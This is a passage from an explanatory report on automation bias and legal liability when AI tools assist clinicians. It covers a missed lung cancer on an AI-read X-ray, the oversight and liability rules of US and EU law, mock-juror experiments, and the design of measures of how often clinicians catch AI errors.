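Changes to the order of work should last longer, because the software can enforce them whether or not anyone pays attention. But clinicians may enter a hasty first guess just to see the AI's answer, which a hospital can detect by tracking the accuracy of first answers over time. Displacement will probably last longest, since the clinician has no advice to get used to, though the first reader may still come to rely on the second.

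Researchers could settle whether a remedy keeps working by measuring its habituation effect, which is the change in the catch rate as clinicians get used to the remedy. They would need three groups of clinicians with equal experience of the AI tool: one that has had the remedy for a year, one that is seeing it for the first time and one that has never had it. They would plant the same errors for all three groups in the same month. Suppose the groups catch 45%, 60% and 40% of the errors, respectively. The remedy's immediate effect is then +20 percentage points (60 − 40) and its habituation effect is −15 (45 − 60), so three quarters of the benefit has gone after a year.

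To have an 80% chance of detecting that 15-point drop, the researchers would need about 173 planted errors in each group, or more if clinicians differ widely. They should also measure how often each group rejects right advice. Clinicians who no longer notice the warning light would reject wrong and right advice as often as they would without it, whereas clinicians who have come to distrust the tool because of the light would reject both more often.

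## Who answers for a decision an AI influenced

A hospital could also try to keep clinicians careful by making them answer for the AI errors they let through. The law already does this to some extent. But a patient harmed by a clinician and an AI tool together may have a claim against the clinician, the hospital or the developer, and each claim has its own rules of proof.

Suppose a radiologist is reading the 140th of 150 chest X-rays. The AI tool labels the image normal, and after six seconds she agrees. Fourteen months later the patient starts coughing blood, and a CT scan shows lung cancer. A second radiologist, who knows where to look, rechecks the X-ray and finds a faint shadow.

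### What the patient would have to prove

In the US, the patient would normally sue the radiologist for negligence under state law. He has to show that she owed him a duty of care, that she breached it, and that the breach harmed him. The duty is rarely disputed. To prove the breach, he needs an expert to testify that a reasonably competent radiologist would have reported the shadow. Missing a cancer isn't negligent in itself, and her lawyers will say the second radiologist had the benefit of hindsight. They may add that the AI missed the shadow too, which suggests it was hard to see. But the AI's agreement doesn't excuse her, because reading the image was her job.

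The patient also has to show that an earlier diagnosis would have made a difference. Suppose prompt treatment would have given him a 40% chance of survival, and he now has a 15% chance. Under the traditional rule, his claim fails because he would probably have died anyway. Many states instead allow a claim for the lost chance of survival, which here is 25 percentage points.

A hospital is generally liable for its employees' negligence, but many American radiologists work for separate companies. The patient could also claim that the hospital itself was careless, for example by setting a pace too fast for anyone to read scans properly.

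A claim against the developer usually requires a defect in the tool or an inadequate warning. American developers can often argue that they warned the physician, whose job was to catch such errors. Federal law also blocks many claims about devices that passed the FDA's most demanding approval process, but the FDA authorized most AI tools that read medical images through a less demanding process, which gives developers less protection.

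| Defendant | What the patient has to show | Records that would matter |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | A competent colleague would have reported the shadow, and acting on it would have helped | The X-ray, her report, her reading time, and when the AI's result appeared |
| Hospital | It employed her, or its own carelessness caused the miss | Worklist, rota, reading targets, and any audits of the tool |
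| Developer | The tool was defective or its warnings inadequate, and this caused the harm | Software version, settings, instructions, and known miss rates for such tumours |

The same record can help either side in a dispute. A six-second review of an X-ray looks damning, unless the log also records careful colleagues spending about six seconds on normal ones.

### Oversight duties in the EU's AI Act

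The AI Act sets separate duties for developers and for the organisations that use their tools. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text as amended in July 2026, requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the tool's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the tool. The developer must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names.

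Awareness is a low bar, since the physicians in the Pakistani ChatGPT trial had all learned to evaluate AI critically and wrong advice still harmed their performance. Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate and doesn't explicitly require a test with real users, though the word "effectively" gives regulators room to ask for one. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, two competent people generally have to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, but no such rule covers chest X-rays.

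Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the tool according to the developer's instructions. If the tool appears to present a risk, the hospital must suspend it and alert the authorities. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that an organisation chart won't prove compliance. It lists better evidence, including a named reviewer with the authority to decide, what triggers an intervention, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally. A hospital could have all of this without knowing whether the reviewer catches errors.

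*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines how the Act divides responsibility for automation bias between developers and users, and how hard the awareness duty would be to enforce. It concludes that the Act's focus on developers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. In the example, the developer could have changed how the tool displays a "normal" result, but only the hospital could have shortened the list.

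Neither article applies to the example yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, which include medical devices according to the law firm Cooley. The duties apply from 2 December 2027 to a separate list of high-risk uses, which includes emergency triage. A tool already on the market before its date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. However, tools intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

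The same regulation weakened the duty to train staff. Employers had to ensure that their staff understood AI, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding. The rules may change again before 2028, because the European Commission (2025) has proposed revising medical device law in a way that would also amend the AI Act's list of regulated products.

Article 26 also requires hospitals to keep the logs they control for a period suited to the tool's purpose, and for at least six months. In the example, the cancer was found after 14 months, so a hospital that had deleted its logs after six could no longer show what the tool displayed, when it appeared, or which version produced it. Hospitals should keep logs for at least as long as the patient has the right to sue.

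### Defective products under EU law

Europe's rules on faulty products will soon cover AI tools explicitly. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), counts software as a product. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Tools already on the market by then stay under the 1985 directive. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) corrected the date from 9 December, which would have left products launched that day covered by neither directive.

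The patient must prove that the tool was defective and that the defect caused his harm, but not that the developer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A tool that misses 10% of cancers isn't necessarily defective just because it missed his. Courts must also consider how people will foreseeably use the product, so his lawyers could argue that radiologists predictably search less when the tool marks a scan as normal, and that the developer should have designed for this. It is unclear how courts will respond.

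Several provisions make his task easier. If he can show that his claim is plausible, the developer has to disclose the relevant evidence it holds. The court presumes a defect if the developer fails to do so, or if the tool didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm. The developer can rebut either presumption. Once Article 14 applies, a tool that people can't oversee effectively might fall under the second presumption, which would give developers a good reason to test oversight with real clinicians, even though the directive doesn't require them to.

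The radiologist's mistake doesn't reduce what a liable developer owes the patient, although the developer may be able to recover a share from her or the hospital under national law. The developer's contract with the hospital can't limit the patient's claim either, so a clause that makes clinicians responsible for every final decision gives the developer no defence against that claim.

A hospital that develops software for its own use can also count as the manufacturer. This could matter for emergency department risk scores, which, as Toro-Tobon points out, hospitals often develop themselves.

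The patient has three years to sue, starting when he knew, or should have known, about the harm, the defect and who was liable. His right to sue normally ends ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. All these periods are far longer than the six months for which hospitals must keep logs.

The directive doesn't cover negligence claims against the radiologist or the hospital, which each country still handles under its own law. The European Commission proposed separate AI liability rules in 2022 but withdrew them in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialists and Greens in the European Parliament called for a new liability law in October 2026, while a leading centre-right member argued that the AI Act was enough.

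### American rules on reviewable advice

In the US, whether the FDA regulates a program depends partly on whether a clinician can check its advice. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which programs count as medical devices. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the FDA document's 29 January version, lists four conditions that software for clinicians must meet to avoid device regulation. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings, must work from ordinary medical information, and must support the clinician's judgement without replacing it. It must also let her independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

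The X-ray tool in the example is a device because it analyses images, however well it explains its output. A program that drafts a diagnosis from the radiologist's written findings may not be subject to oversight, but it would be a device if it also analysed the scan. The FDA also considers urgency. It doesn't intend to regulate some programs that estimate a patient's future risk of heart trouble, but a program that predicts heart trouble in the next 24 hours remains a device. The reason given in the guidance is that clinicians facing an urgent decision probably won't have time to review the basis for the advice, and that automation bias increases under time pressure.

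To show that clinicians can review the advice, developers are expected to explain in plain language what data and methods they used and how they validated the program. The program should also point out missing or unexpected data. Developers may need to do usability testing, but only "in some cases". A program can therefore escape regulation because clinicians are able to check its advice, even if no one has shown that they check it. The guidance is not binding.

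For image readers that remain devices, the reader studies that the FDA may require say little about the 140th X-ray of the day.

US negligence law doesn't require hospitals to measure in advance how well clinicians oversee AI. Courts decide after a harm whether people took reasonable care. But if most hospitals began to measure how often their clinicians catch AI errors, an expert could testify that a hospital that never did so was careless.

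### What mock jurors blame

Bernstein and colleagues (2025) tested how ordinary Americans judge a radiologist who missed an abnormality. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes two hypothetical lawsuits, one over a missed brain bleed and the other over a missed abnormality in the chest. The researchers randomly assigned more than 1,300 mock jurors to one of five versions, according to AZmed, a company that sells AI for radiology. One version didn't mention AI. The other four varied whether the AI had found the abnormality and whether jurors learned how often it was wrong.

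| Jurors who found the radiologist liable | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| AI found the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |

The radiologist in the X-ray example belongs in the bottom row. The AI's mistake would help her case, but nearly two thirds of these jurors would still have blamed her.

When jurors learned that half of the AI's positive findings were false alarms, the share who blamed the radiologist for missing a brain bleed fell from 72.9% to 48.8%. A hospital that measures its tool's false alarms may therefore be able to protect a radiologist who reasonably dismissed an alert.

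When a radiologist reads a scan relative to the AI's alert can also affect how jurors judge her. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports on a 2026 experiment by the same research team with 282 mock jurors. In both versions, the AI flagged a brain scan and the radiologist wrongly found no bleed. Nearly 75% of jurors thought she had failed in her duty when she read the scan only once, after the alert, compared with 53% when she read it both before and after. If the two groups were equal in size, the difference of 22 percentage points has a margin of error of about 11 points.

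Reading every scan twice takes time, and AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether the second reading would reduce a radiologist's blame when the AI misses an abnormality. Jurors might think a radiologist who looked twice had even less excuse for missing it.

These percentages don't predict verdicts. The participants read a short description and heard no expert testimony, and most real malpractice cases settle out of court. The differences between the versions are more informative than the percentages themselves, because only the AI's role changed.

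Together the experiments suggest that a radiologist who follows the AI into a mistake may well be blamed, and that one who wrongly overrides it is more likely to be. Suppose she dismisses 100 of the AI's alerts, and 99 of them are false alarms. The one patient with cancer may sue her, and his lawyers will show the jury the alert, but the 99 patients she spared a needless CT scan will not appear in court. The safest choice for her would be to order the scan every time. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, told Penn State that patients then face anxiety and unnecessary tests.

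When the AI finds nothing, a radiologist who suspects a shadow still takes little legal risk by ordering a CT scan. But if she hasn't noticed one, the AI's negative result gives her a little legal protection, and so slightly less reason to look again.

### Whether accountability improves checking

In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave people a simulated flight task with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. People who expected to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer omission and commission errors than people who did not. The experiment is old and didn't involve clinicians, but it shows that accountability can reduce automation bias.

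A 2023 experiment suggests that it can also increase deference. Radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart, deciding each time whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer. The radiologists worked alone in the first session. In the other three, they received results that they thought came from different AI programs, but the researchers had written the results and made 12 of them wrong. In one of these sessions, the radiologists were told that the AI's results would stay in the patient's file, and in another that the results would be deleted. In the last session, the results were again kept, and a box marked any suspicious area.

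| Errors when the AI was wrong | No AI | Result kept | Result deleted | Kept, with a box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed (AI said normal) | 2.7% | 33.0% | 26.7% | 20.7% |
| Needless follow-ups (AI said abnormal) | 51.4% | 86.0% | 80.5% | 80.5% |

Radiologists missed more cancers and called for more needless follow-ups when they thought the AI's result would stay on file. The difference was statistically significant for needless follow-ups (p = 0.03) but not for missed cancers (p = 0.13). Both differences rest on very little data. The analysis covered five radiologists and excluded a sixth, who had guessed that the researchers were studying his or her behaviour. Each of the five judged eight false alarms per session, for a total of 40 decisions, so a gap of 5.5 percentage points is about two decisions. The radiologists also knew that nobody could sue them over an experiment, so real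 legal risk might have a larger effect.

If the result is real, it fits the flight experiment. People who have to justify their accuracy have a reason to check a machine's output, but if they fear a record of disagreeing with it, they have a reason to agree whether it is right or wrong.

Deleting the AI's results would be a poor solution because the patient would lose evidence and the hospital could no longer calculate a catch rate. The apparent benefit is also small. Wrong results raised the share of missed cancers from 2.7% to 33.0% when they were kept and to 26.7% when they were deleted. The box seems to have helped more, but that session always came last, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

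A hospital could instead keep the results and record the radiologist's reason for disagreeing. One sentence, such as "old scar, unchanged since 2023", would show a court that she had considered the alert. But asking for a reason only when she disagreed would make agreeing easier, so the software should also ask in a random sample of cases where she agrees.

### How much of the blame belongs to the clinician

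The case for keeping clinicians responsible is partly practical. The radiologist is the last person who can stop the error before it reaches the patient, and if she faced no consequences, she would have less reason to look for it. Patients also want someone who can explain the decision, which a developer in another country can't easily do. Parsons and Rodman's argument about ownership also supports keeping clinicians responsible.

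Toro-Tobon objects that putting a clinician in the loop shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors. The doctor didn't design the tool, and often she didn't choose it or decide how many images she has to read. The threat of a lawsuit doesn't give her more time to read each one.

Negligence law also has trouble holding hospitals to account for how fast they make radiologists work. Suppose an AI tool misses 80 cancers at a large hospital over ten years. At a reasonable pace, radiologists would catch 40 of them. The hospital raises the pace and they catch only 32, so 48 cancers are missed instead of 40. The faster pace caused 8 of those 48 misses, but nobody can tell which. Each patient has only a one in six chance of having been harmed by the pace, so none can show that it probably caused their harm. A patient can still sue the radiologist if an expert testifies that the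 cancer was visible, but the radiologist may then be held responsible for a miss that the hospital's pace caused.

Each party should probably answer for what it could have changed. If the radiologist approved the X-ray without opening it, she is largely to blame. If she looked at it as carefully as the schedule allowed, at the end of a list her hospital knew was too long, the hospital deserves more of the blame. The developer should answer for misses it knew about and didn't disclose, and for a display that discourages clinicians from searching the image. The new Product Liability Directive moves in this direction by keeping the developer liable for a defective tool even if a clinician failed to catch its error. But the patient gets nothing under the directive if the tool was as safe as he could expect and the failure was in how the hospital used it.

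This division would also require evidence that hospitals rarely have. To show that a list was too long, someone must have measured whether radiologists catch fewer errors at the end of it.

### Monitoring data in court and in discipline

A hospital that measures each radiologist's catch rate creates records that others may want to use against her. Suppose her file shows she caught 60% of planted errors last year, when the department averaged 75%. A patient's lawyers might use this figure to argue that the hospital knew she was a weak reader and let her keep working. American courts generally don't allow past mistakes as proof that someone was careless on a particular occasion, but they may allow them as proof of what the hospital knew.

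Whether the lawyers could get the figure depends on where they are. Most US states protect hospitals' internal peer reviews to some degree, and a 2005 federal law protects some safety data that hospitals collect for outside patient safety organisations. Neither normally covers the medical record, including the image and the signed report. In the EU, the disclosure rules in the Product Liability Directive apply to the developer, which may hold data on how long radiologists looked at the tool's results. Courts there must limit disclosure to what is necessary and protect trade secrets.

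A radiologist's measured catch rate may also be a very poor guide to their skill. If each radiologist sees 20 planted errors a year and has a true catch rate of 75%, about one in ten will score 60% or less by chance. In a department of 20 equally good radiologists, that is about two people. A manager who disciplined the lowest scorers would mostly be punishing people for bad luck, and a jury could make the same mistake. The airport researchers wanted far more than 20 planted threats per screener before anyone judged an individual.

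Disciplining clinicians for poor scores would also change what the scores measure, because clinicians can improve them without making patients safer. A radiologist who fears a low catch rate can reject every doubtful output, or ask a colleague to warn her about the planted cases. If her manager tracks reading time instead, she can leave the image open while she answers an email.

Hospitals have a similar incentive not to measure oversight. A hospital that never measures it can plead ignorance, but if it finds a catch rate of 40% and does nothing, it has created strong evidence against itself. As long as the law doesn't require measurement, a cautious hospital lawyer might well advise against it. Legislators could remove this incentive by requiring hospitals to measure oversight and by protecting individual results from use in lawsuits, as many states already do for peer review.

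Pooled results need less protection, because they reveal more about the tool and the working conditions than about any one person. They could help the radiologist in the example. If the hospital's figures showed that most of her colleagues missed the same kind of shadow after the 100th X-ray, her lawyers could argue that she had performed as well as a competent radiologist would have in her place. The patient's lawyers could use the same figures against the hospital.

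Individual results are still useful for coaching and, if they stay poor over many cases, for deciding whether someone should keep reading with the tool. A hospital could agree with its staff in advance on how many cases it needs before it acts, and on counting correct AI advice that clinicians reject as well as AI errors they miss. It should also compare each clinician with colleagues who read similar cases at similar times of day, since a radiologist who works all the night shifts may catch a smaller share of errors for that reason alone.
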